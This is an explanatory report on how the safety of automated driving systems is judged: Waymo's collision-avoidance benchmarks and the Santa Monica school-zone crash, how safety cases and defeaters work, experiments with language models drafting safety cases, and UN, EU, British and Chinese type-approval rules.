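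Waymo divided its scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the ADS had to have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model, so a good result with cars could not make up for a bad one with pedestrians. This is a demanding standard for reacting in an emergency, but the tests covered only conflicts that somebody else started and assumed that no sensor had failed.

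It is less informative about what happens before the emergency. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked earlier and harder, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes. The new behaviour also changed when the reference driver began its evasive manoeuvre, so the two versions were not measured against the same benchmark.

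### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the now-empty vehicle turned into a street where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. It braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries.

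Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the speed at impact below 6 miles an hour. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Waymo did not name the model or publish the calculation. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the difference.

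That is a real benefit, but the comparison seems to start with the human already driving at 17 miles an hour. If the ADS began braking half a second after the child appeared, Waymo's figures imply that the vehicle was then about seven metres from the point of impact, and that the human would have started braking after 0.76 seconds. At 12 miles an hour, the same human would have stopped about a metre short of her. This is a rough calculation that ignores the child's movement, and the exact distances depend on the assumed half-second, but a modest reduction in speed could have prevented more harm than the faster reaction did.

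Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that models like NIEON leave out this earlier choice. They measure the response once the child is visible, but a careful driver would already have slowed down because children are likely to run into the road during school drop-off. He applies the same reasoning to a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier, arguing that a careful driver might have moved over after noticing that someone had just parked. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

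Koopman wrote roughly a week after the crash, before the NTSB published the vehicle's speed and the speed limit. He contrasted a careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but the Waymo vehicle was going 8 miles an hour below the limit, so it may already have been responding to its surroundings. Nothing published shows that most parents would have driven at 12 miles an hour on that street, either. His objection to the comparison still holds, because a model that starts at the vehicle's own speed cannot show whether that speed was reasonable.

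Federal investigators are asking about that speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) announced an investigation into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools and whether they obey posted speed limits. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

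Tests of caution are less developed than tests of reaction. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, found that virtual scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, and proposed a framework for judging driving behaviour more broadly. The difficulty is specifying, in a reference model, how much a crossing guard, a queue of parents' cars or a school timetable should lower the vehicle's speed. A test could start the simulation half a minute earlier, outside the school, and score how fast the vehicle passes the queue, including in runs where no child appears.

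## How a safety case is built and where it can fail

Track tests, simulations and road mileage each provide part of the evidence on whether a fleet is safe enough to release. In a safety case, the developer combines this evidence into one argument. The argument covers every known hazard and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, so that a critic can identify the exact step that fails. A safety case can be well organised and still wrong, and most of the debate is about how to detect such errors.

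### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, for example that a car can stop within 10 metres from 20 miles an hour. Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as the results of 50 brake tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If all 50 tests used one car, an argument is needed to apply the results to the rest of the fleet. It might be that the tested car had the heaviest load and the most worn tyres the developer allows, so the other cars should stop at least as quickly.

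A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, called subclaims. The developer also has to state the context, such as the software version and the ODD, and any assumptions, which are statements the argument relies on but doesn't prove.

High-hazard industries used safety cases long before carmakers did. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case to the regulator. Nuclear, rail and aerospace engineers also use safety cases. Lee and colleagues point out that these industries could rely on precise specifications and predictable components, so a safety argument stayed largely valid until the design changed. An argument about a learned driving policy lacks that stability, because the developer may not discover what the policy can do until after training it.

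Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and circles contain the evidence. Rounded boxes give the context, and ovals give the assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. A reader can follow any branch down from the top goal to see whether it ends in evidence, but has to read the test report to judge that evidence.

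### A child behind a parked car

Suppose a developer has to argue about the hazard that a child runs out from behind a parked car. The numbers here are invented. The top claim is that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk to such a child, and the context is dry streets near schools, in daylight, with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. To make the claim testable, the developer decides that the front of the vehicle must never hit the child at more than 2.5 metres per second (6 miles an hour). The highest possible impact speed is

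v − b·(T − t)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, b is its braking deceleration, t is the time the ADS takes to respond, and T is the time between the child appearing and reaching the vehicle's path. If the vehicle stays 2 metres away from parked cars and the child runs at 2.5 metres per second, T is 0.8 seconds. With t = 0.3 seconds and b = 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle slows by 3.5 metres per second before the child reaches its path. It must therefore pass parked cars at no more than 6 metres per second (13 miles an hour). At the speed limit, it could hit the child at 17 miles an hour. It would have to drive at 8 miles an hour to rule out a frontal impact entirely.

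The strategy is to argue separately about each factor that determines the impact speed, and then about the monitor that intervenes if the planner fails. Each subclaim has its own evidence and its own safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold for judging whether the subclaim still holds on the road.

| Subclaim | Evidence | SPI and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: the ADS passes parked cars at 6 metres per second or less, at least 2 metres away | Recorded school streets replayed on the new software; test drives | Passes that break either limit: at most 1 in 10,000 |
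| Detection: the ADS registers the child and orders full braking within 0.3 seconds | Track tests with child mannequins; simulations in varied light | Pedestrians emerging from behind a vehicle whom the ADS registers later than that: at most 1 in 100 |
| Braking: the vehicle slows at 7 metres per second squared | Brake tests with a full load and worn tyres | Emergency stops on dry roads with weaker braking: at most 1 in 1,000 |
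| Monitor: if the planner drives too fast or fails to brake, a monitor with its own sensors brakes in time | Faults inserted into the planner on a track and in simulation | Planner errors that the monitor also misses: at most 1 in 100 |

The argument assumes the child runs at no more than 2.5 metres per second, so the top claim could be false even if all four subclaims were true. For example, a child on a scooter at 4 metres per second would reach the vehicle's path in half a second, and the vehicle would hit the child at up to 4.6 metres per second (10 miles an hour).

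An objection can also defeat a single subclaim. Suppose every mannequin in the track tests was at least 1.2 metres tall, and the ADS takes half a second to detect a smaller child. The possible impact speed then rises to 3.9 metres per second. The test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the subclaim about detection for all children.

The detection SPI could reveal this without a crash. After each drive, software can find the first moment in the recordings when any part of a pedestrian was visible, and measure how long the ADS took to register the person. If small children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians who emerge from behind vehicles, and the ADS detects all of them late, the SPI will exceed its threshold of 1 per cent. If they make up only 0.2 per cent, the problem will stay hidden unless the developer counts small children separately.

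The speed limit also lengthens journeys. A 500-metre street takes 83 seconds at 6 metres per second and 45 at the legal limit, so a developer might apply the rule only near schools. Children run out on other streets too, so the safety case would then need another branch for those streets, probably with a higher permitted impact speed. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its approach, gives a limit on speed where the view is blocked as an example of a possible safety measure.

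### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's reference model, led the drafting. Most of the standard consists of prompts, which are lists of hazards, faults and common mistakes that the safety case has to consider. The developer can argue that a prompt doesn't apply to its vehicles but can't ignore it. The prompts also cover refuelling, towing and maintenance, so a team that had overlooked what happens when a tow truck lifts a robotaxi would have to consider it.

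The standard also requires an independent assessor to check whether the safety case meets the standard. The assessor must be sufficiently independent of the people who built the case, but does not have to come from an outside firm. The third main requirement is SPIs, which must test the claims in the argument, so a count of crashes alone would not be enough.

UL 4600 lets a developer choose its sensors, its notation, how many miles it drives in testing and how much risk is acceptable. As Favarò and colleagues quote it, the standard defines "acceptable" as "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case". Two companies with very different crash rates could therefore both conform to the standard.

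### Four ways to define acceptable risk

Suppose that, over the same distance, average drivers, careful drivers and two automated systems would injure these numbers of people:

| | Car occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Careful drivers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| System A | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| System B | 20 | 25 | 45 |

If the criterion is to be better than an average driver, both systems pass. The argument for this criterion is that System A prevents injuries when it takes over from average drivers, so delaying its deployment would lead to more injuries. But careful drivers would be less safe if they switched to System A.

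Only System B passes if the standard is a careful driver. Many people would expect a company that sells driving to meet this standard, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics on careful drivers, so developers have to model them. The comparison of four reference models showed that the choice of model can change whether a system passes.

System B would fail a rule that no group may be worse off than with average drivers, because it injures more pedestrians and cyclists than they do. The rule protects people outside the vehicles, but a safe system can fail it by chance. If an authority tests 20 groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 per cent chance of wrongly finding at least one group worse off.

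The fourth criterion, absence of unreasonable risk, is the usual one in industry standards. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This lets an assessor consider facts that the totals leave out. If a third of System A's injuries came from a braking fault that engineers could fix in a week, releasing the system today would be hard to justify, even though it beats the average driver. But the definition sets no numerical limit, so a developer that applies it decides what society would accept from its own product.

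### What Waymo and Aurora publish

In 2025, Waymo acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to build a safety case for deployment. The top goal in Waymo's own case is the absence of unreasonable risk. A 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues divides hazards into three types: architectural, such as a blind spot between sensors; behavioural, such as driving too close to others; and operational, such as badly secured cargo.

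For each of its testing methods, Waymo then makes a claim with two subclaims: that the pass criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the ADS meets it. Waymo also records which situations each method covers, so that other methods can fill gaps such as those left by its collision avoidance tests.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Three concern engineering work: system safety, cybersecurity, and the verification of requirements. Six concern predicted driving performance: collision avoidance, crash rates, obstruction of traffic, compliance with road rules, behaviour around vulnerable road users, and crashes that could cause severe injury. The last three cover how the company handles bugs, known risks and problems in service.

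These criteria combine several definitions of acceptable risk. Waymo compares the predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, and compares emergency reactions with a model of an attentive driver. It also separately reviews results for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users against targets that depend on the context, which is a weaker requirement than a rule that no such group may be worse off.

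No formula combines the twelve results, because Favarò and colleagues think the total risk cannot yet be completely quantified. The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, for example by capping the fleet's mileage or starting in some cities before others. A single event has blocked a release, although no criterion formally outranks the others.

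Waymo does not publish the completed arguments, most of the evidence or the targets in the 2025 paper. The missing targets matter most because without them outsiders can't judge whether the fleet meets Waymo's own criteria. For example, one criterion covers improper stops, stranded vehicles and delays to other traffic. After the power cut and the fireworks in San Francisco, outsiders couldn't tell whether the fleet had missed its target or whether the target allowed such events.

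Aurora, the driverless truck company, has published its tree of claims, whereas Waymo keeps its own private. Aurora's framework, first released in 2021, is written in GSN. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. Each of the five divides into more detailed claims. "Proficient" covers normal driving, "fail-safe" covers faults, and "resilient" covers foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.

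A regulator could use Aurora's tree to check for missing branches, such as one covering a truck that breaks down in a tunnel. The tree is less useful for judging a particular truck, because the public framework omits the evidence needed to support its claims. Waymo has published more about how it tests each release and who approves it. Neither company has published enough for an outsider to trace one hazard from the top claim to the test results.

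Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, the outside auditor of its remote assistance, had also spent several months auditing its safety case programme against industry standards and best practices. According to EVMagz, these were an industry consortium's recommendations for assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, a standard on the structure and content of assurance cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has an orderly process. But neither document sets an acceptable crash rate, and Waymo's announcement is about the programme, so it should not be read as a certificate that a particular release is safe.

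### Doubts and probabilities

Engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. In the example of the child, a recording in which the ADS took 0.6 seconds to respond would contradict the subclaim about detection. A faulty clock on the test track would discredit the evidence. The missing small mannequins are a third kind of defeater, because the evidence is sound but doesn't support the whole subclaim.

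Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The writers record each doubt next to the claim it threatens. They must refute it with evidence, change the argument or the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. The aim is to examine the argument until no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can be certain that an argument has reached that point, but a reviewer can see which doubts the writers considered.

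An assessor can combine confidence in separate subclaims into a single number by multiplying, but only if the subclaims fail independently. If the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four subclaims about the child, multiplying gives 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, for all four together. If one faulty data logger would invalidate all four at once and nothing else could, the correct figure is 95 per cent. If no two subclaims can fail together, it is 80 per cent. The range is narrow for four subclaims, but for 100 subclaims at 99 per cent each, multiplying gives 37 per cent, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent.

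Multiplying the assessor's confidence in each subclaim also gives a more detailed argument a lower figure. Suppose the developer replaces the subclaim about detection with five narrower ones, for bright light, shade, low sun, small children and partly hidden children. There are now eight subclaims, and if the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the product falls to 66 per cent, although the argument is more thorough. The product also doesn't account for the child on the scooter, because no subclaim covers scooters.

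Even a correct figure would be easy to misread, because it gives the chance that every subclaim is true, not the chance that a child gets hurt. If the ADS responds in 0.32 seconds instead of 0.3, the subclaim about detection is false, but the impact speed rises by only 0.14 metres per second.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) lists several more sophisticated calculations that researchers have tried. Bayesian networks can represent a shared cause such as the faulty logger, but somebody has to supply its probability. Another approach counts how many known doubts the developer has eliminated, say eight out of ten. This avoids invented probabilities, but the two remaining doubts may be the serious ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reopening a claim automatically when confidence in it drops below a threshold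 such as 0.95. They illustrate the idea with a nuclear inspection robot and have so far implemented only the part that applies before deployment. Such numbers can help engineers decide which claim to examine next, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a vehicle.

### Criticisms and replies

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in preparing it had missed serious design flaws, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was "safe anyway" and looked for support for that conclusion.

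The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers this confirmation bias natural in safety cases, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. Favarò and colleagues report her criticism that GSN can encourage the bias through its tree structure and its treatment of claims as independent. She would prefer engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Waymo responds by adding two columns to its tables of arguments, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. Different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The counter-arguments column also records why Waymo rejected each alternative, so it documents doubts the company has already answered. A reviewer whose job is to refute the case, and who gets credit for succeeding, would be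 a stronger safeguard.

Haddon-Cave also found that the Nimrod safety case had become a paperwork exercise. A safety case of several hundred pages can take up engineers' time without changing the vehicle. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found maintenance of safety cases to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. Defenders answer that these problems come from a badly run process, and Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. Waymo says it built its case from tests it already used to approve releases, which makes the document less likely to diverge from the engineering. A regulator can check whether a safety case affects the engineering by asking which design changes or delayed releases resulted from it.

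Selective evidence is harder to detect. A developer that runs ten kinds of test can present only the seven that went well, and a reader of the safety case may never learn about the others. According to the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues, Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, so managers can't lower them after seeing the results. This is a good safeguard within the company. To convince outsiders, Waymo could confidentially give an authority the list of tests and targets beforehand.

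The most basic criticism of safety cases is that there is little proof they reduce harm. The history of industries that adopted them can't settle the matter, because other things changed at the same time. After Piper Alpha, for instance, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Supporters can reply that a fixed list of tests is no better proven for automated driving, and that a written argument at least lets others find its gaps. That seems a good reason to require safety cases, but it gives little reason to trust one that nobody outside the company has challenged. Favarò and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that a well-made argument does not imply a good ADS.

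### Drafts by language models

Because safety cases are long and expensive to write, researchers have used language models to draft them. An early experiment, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), used GPT-4 to generate 32 safety cases resembling two existing ones. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tried this on the component of a real driving system that predicts where other road users will go.

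They first wrote a safety case by hand. They listed ways in which the component could go wrong, such as assigning an obstacle the wrong priority, and derived four safety goals from them. They then filled in existing argument templates, known as patterns. The result had 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals and five pieces of evidence. Next, they asked GPT-4o to produce a safety case for the same component and compared its text with theirs. With expert help, the model received the pattern, the rules of the notation, a worked example from another system and information about Apollo. Without help, it received only a short request. These are the averages of five runs, on scales where 1 means identical:

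| Measure | With expert help | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Overlap of words and phrases | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The scores with expert help look good, but the information about Apollo included material the researchers had produced while writing their own version, so the model was arranging the results of a hazard analysis that humans had already done. Similarity of meaning is also a risky way to score a safety argument, because a draft that confuses 0.3 seconds with 3 seconds would still score highly.

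The human version was a doubtful standard too. Apollo's developers had not reviewed it, and its authors assumed that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour in operation. It requires predicted positions to be accurate to 0.001 metres on average, but no system can predict where a pedestrian will walk to within a millimetre. Yet when two of the authors rated the first draft on nine criteria, such as clarity and the handling of counter-evidence, the average was 1.28, where 1 is the best mark. A safety case can evidently score well on such criteria while containing a requirement that nobody could meet.

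In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on such uses. Eight of the works tested whether their method worked, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it worked for full safety arguments. The tests mostly checked whether a model knew the notation or could reproduce small published examples, which may have been in its training data. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider.

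These experiments used older models, and current ones would probably write better drafts, but Graydon and Lehman's main objection applies however well a draft is written. They argue that the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and that people may be worse at checking a fluent draft than at working out the argument themselves. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using models for the checking as well, through automatic review of safety cases written in GSN. If similar models write and review a case, they may overlook the same hazard, much as a planner and monitor can miss the same pedestrian.

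Asking a model to suggest defeaters seems less risky than asking it to write claims, since an engineer can discard a bad suggestion. Graydon and Lehman would still compare it with a checklist of common defeaters, which might work as well and would be much easier to verify.

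## Approval before deployment under UN, EU, British and Chinese rules

A developer decides for itself when to stop criticising its own safety case. Under type approval, a government authority examines a vehicle or system before anyone may sell it, and can refuse approval. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, voted for two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 extends type approval to the ADS, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a model that countries can use for their own laws. Both leave much of the decision to an assessor's judgement of the developer's evidence.

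### Two agreements with different effects

The two texts share most of their technical content, and both exist because countries regulate vehicles differently. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. When an authority in one country that applies the regulation approves a type of vehicle, the others recognise the approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again in each one.

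GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template that each country may write into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

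The June vote established GTR 26 as a template, but Regulation 185 needs a further step. According to United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, which cannot be before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match the legal notice. The regulation will not bind a country that objects, or one that agrees but gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

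According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation provides a framework within which countries can issue approvals. It does not itself allow any vehicle onto public roads. The forum also amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations, because many were written for vehicles with a driver and a steering wheel.

### From application to decision

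Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a robotaxi that drives on city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, in rain but not in snow. The manufacturer first describes the system and its ODD. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises a draft of GTR 26 that requires this description to cover geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the vehicle will meet. If the manufacturer writes only "rain", the assessor can't tell whether a test in drizzle is enough, and should ask for a limit on how heavy the rain can be that the vehicle can measure.

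The EU has had its own rules for driverless systems since 2022. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer must describe on its application form the sensors and where they are installed, the maps, and any outside infrastructure the vehicle needs. It must also give its acceptance criteria, its strategy for handling failures and the conditions under which the vehicle asks a remote operator for help. The form also requires an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram. An assessor can learn a good deal about a modular system from such a diagram, but may learn less about a pure end-to-end system, which might appear as a single block.

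The assessor also audits the safety management system (SMS), the manufacturer's processes for finding risks, deciding what to do about them and following up. A useful audit might take one fault that test drivers reported a year ago and trace who judged its severity, who approved the fix and whether anyone could have held back a release because of it.

Some proposed changes to the guidance document that accompanies the rules would reduce what is expected of manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2026 proposal to drop the expectation that manufacturers develop their staff's competence through structured training. The assessor would instead look for training plans and signs that the manufacturer maintains them. Another proposal removed the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". With these changes, a company could pass with plans that nobody follows, unless other parts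 of the audit examine whether the plans and channels work.

The assessor then checks whether the safety case and the list of scenarios behind it cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to Sidley, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional testing to back up a claim. For the robotaxi, an assessor might ask what happens when a dog runs into the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Regulation 185 already lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

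Evidence counts only if the simulator or track that produced it suits the claim. If the manufacturer has compared simulated braking with real braking only on dry roads, the assessor can reject the simulated results for rain and ask for track tests on wet asphalt.

The assessor can repeat some of the manufacturer's tests. These confirmatory tests are too few to measure how safe the vehicle is, so they mainly show whether the manufacturer's results are accurate. Suppose the manufacturer reports 10,000 results and 1 per cent of them are wrong. An assessor who repeats 50 tests at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a wrong result, and would need to repeat about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. If the assessor can repeat only a few tests, it makes more sense to pick those where an error would do the most harm, such as tests with children near parked cars in the rain.

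The draft of GTR 26 set no quantitative performance limits, so an authority can rarely refuse approval because a number is too high. The authority has to identify a requirement that the manufacturer has not shown it meets. For example, the ODD description might be incomplete, a claim in the safety case might lack evidence, or a confirmatory test might contradict the reported result.

Some requirements are open to interpretation, such as the rule that the driving behaviour of the automated driving system "shall not cause a collision". If a robotaxi hits a child who runs out between two parked cars, the manufacturer can argue that the child caused the collision, while the assessor can argue that the vehicle's speed did. The EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, also lets authorities refuse a type that meets every requirement but still presents a serious risk to safety.

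### What counts as a competent and careful driver

The overall standard in both UN texts is that the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 uses the same phrase to define careless driving, which is driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered this standard and two others when they prepared Britain's new law on automated vehicles. One alternative would require a vehicle to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the other would require it to be safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three standards were too low. Others wanted risk to be distributed fairly or insisted that the standard be measurable.

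The hard part of applying the careful-driver standard is measuring whether a vehicle meets it, because an approval authority has to judge millions of manoeuvres in advance, without crash statistics for careful drivers. A court, by contrast, judges one manoeuvre after the event and can ask what a careful person would have done.

Under a proposal for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is and how they apply the idea. No approach is presumed better than another. A manufacturer may compare the ADS with a reference driver, set out the behaviour it expects, or combine methods. It must also account for national differences, since careful driving in a city full of cyclists includes checks that matter less on a rural highway.

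If the manufacturer uses data on human drivers, it has to select and process the data appropriately. This choice can settle the result. Suppose human drivers in a city have two injury crashes per million miles. To estimate the rate for careful drivers, the manufacturer removes careless ones from the data, along with the miles they drove. The shares in this table are invented:

| Drivers removed | Their share of injury crashes | Their share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles among the rest |
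|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Drunk | 10% | 2% | 1.84 |
| Drunk, speeding or distracted | 30% | 10% | 1.56 |

An ADS with a predicted rate of 1.7 would count as safer than careful drivers if the manufacturer excluded only drunk drivers from the benchmark, but as more dangerous if it also excluded those who were speeding or distracted. A manufacturer could reasonably propose either benchmark, so an assessor should ask for the result under several definitions and be suspicious if the ADS passes under only one.

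Reference driver models leave just as much room for discretion, since the choice of model can decide whether an ADS passes. The guidance could narrow the choice by listing acceptable models for common situations, but that would favour some approaches over others, which the proposal avoids.

The guidance is also behind schedule relative to the regulation. The forum's working party on automated vehicles reviewed a version in September 2026, after an earlier meeting had dealt with nearly 60 requested changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent the text to WP.29's November session for consideration only, with possible adoption in March 2027. The version for that session, dated 13 November, covers everything from the application to monitoring after deployment. Some countries wanted to finish sooner, but others feared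 that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. If Regulation 185 enters into force at the end of January, the first manufacturers could apply before the forum has adopted any guidance on how to assess them.

### How the EU, Britain and China differ

The UN texts leave national and regional authorities a good deal to decide. These are the main sets of rules:

| Rules | What they cover | Safety standard | Status |
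|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | ADS in cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles | At least a competent and careful human driver | In force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| GTR 26 | ADS, as a model for national law | The same | Established in June 2026; each country decides whether to use it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks (2022 text) | No more risk than comparable manual driving (2022 text) | In force since 2022; amended in March 2026 |
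| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles on British roads | At least a competent human driver (draft principles) | Full regulations planned for late 2027 |
| China's GB 44721 | ADS in new types of vehicle | Based on the draft of GTR 26, with more detailed provisions | Published in July 2026; applies to new types from July 2027 |

CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* calls the EU regulation the first of its kind in the world. As adopted in 2022, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated facilities. The robotaxi in the example would fit the first category if its manufacturer defined the streets where it operates.

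The EU's 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be a lower bar than the UN's. If "manually driven" refers to average drivers, an ADS can avoid unreasonable risk under the EU definition and still be less safe than a competent and careful driver.

The EU text is stricter about remote staff. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes at a standstill, or prompt a stopped vehicle to move to a better place at up to 6 kilometres an hour, but "shall not drive" it. This might allow Waymo's tool for prompting a vehicle to move at 2 miles an hour, as long as the ADS keeps performing the driving task. It would not allow Tesla's practice of letting remote staff drive a badly placed car.

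An EU approval covers the vehicle, but member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles use their roads and how local transport services operate. A robotaxi could therefore have a valid approval in a country that does not yet allow robotaxi services. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

In Britain, a vehicle first needs technical approval, and Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to play a central part at that stage. The government then makes a second decision, under the Automated Vehicles Act, on whether to authorise the vehicle as self-driving. It judges the vehicle against a Statement of Safety Principles, which it published in draft in June 2026. Ministers still have to make detailed regulations on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring vehicles in use.

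Every authorised vehicle will also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and is responsible for how it drives. According to a UK government policy paper, quoting the proposal on which the Act builds, this could be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them. The authority also checks the company's reputation and finances, because a purely technical approval would not address the risk that the company goes bankrupt a year after deployment and cannot fix its software.

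Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) describes the draft standard as notably higher than the one for human drivers. That seems overstated, given the definition of careless driving in the 1988 Act. But many people fall short of the standard in that definition without being prosecuted, so a system that always met it would still drive better than they do. For now, British robotaxis are supervised. Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel.

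China helped draft the UN texts and then wrote its own mandatory standard, GB 44721. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the working party in January that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 with additional and more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions make it easier to compare manufacturers and leave less to an assessor's judgement, but like any fixed list of tests, they miss situations the list leaves out. Because China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, it need not recognise approvals that European authorities grant under Regulation 185.

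### Whether assessors can do the job

All these arrangements depend on assessors who can tell whether a safety case is sound or just well written. Assessing brakes takes a track and a measuring device, but assessing an automated driving system (ADS) also requires an understanding of neural networks, simulation, statistics and how companies make decisions. Developers also compete to hire people with these skills.

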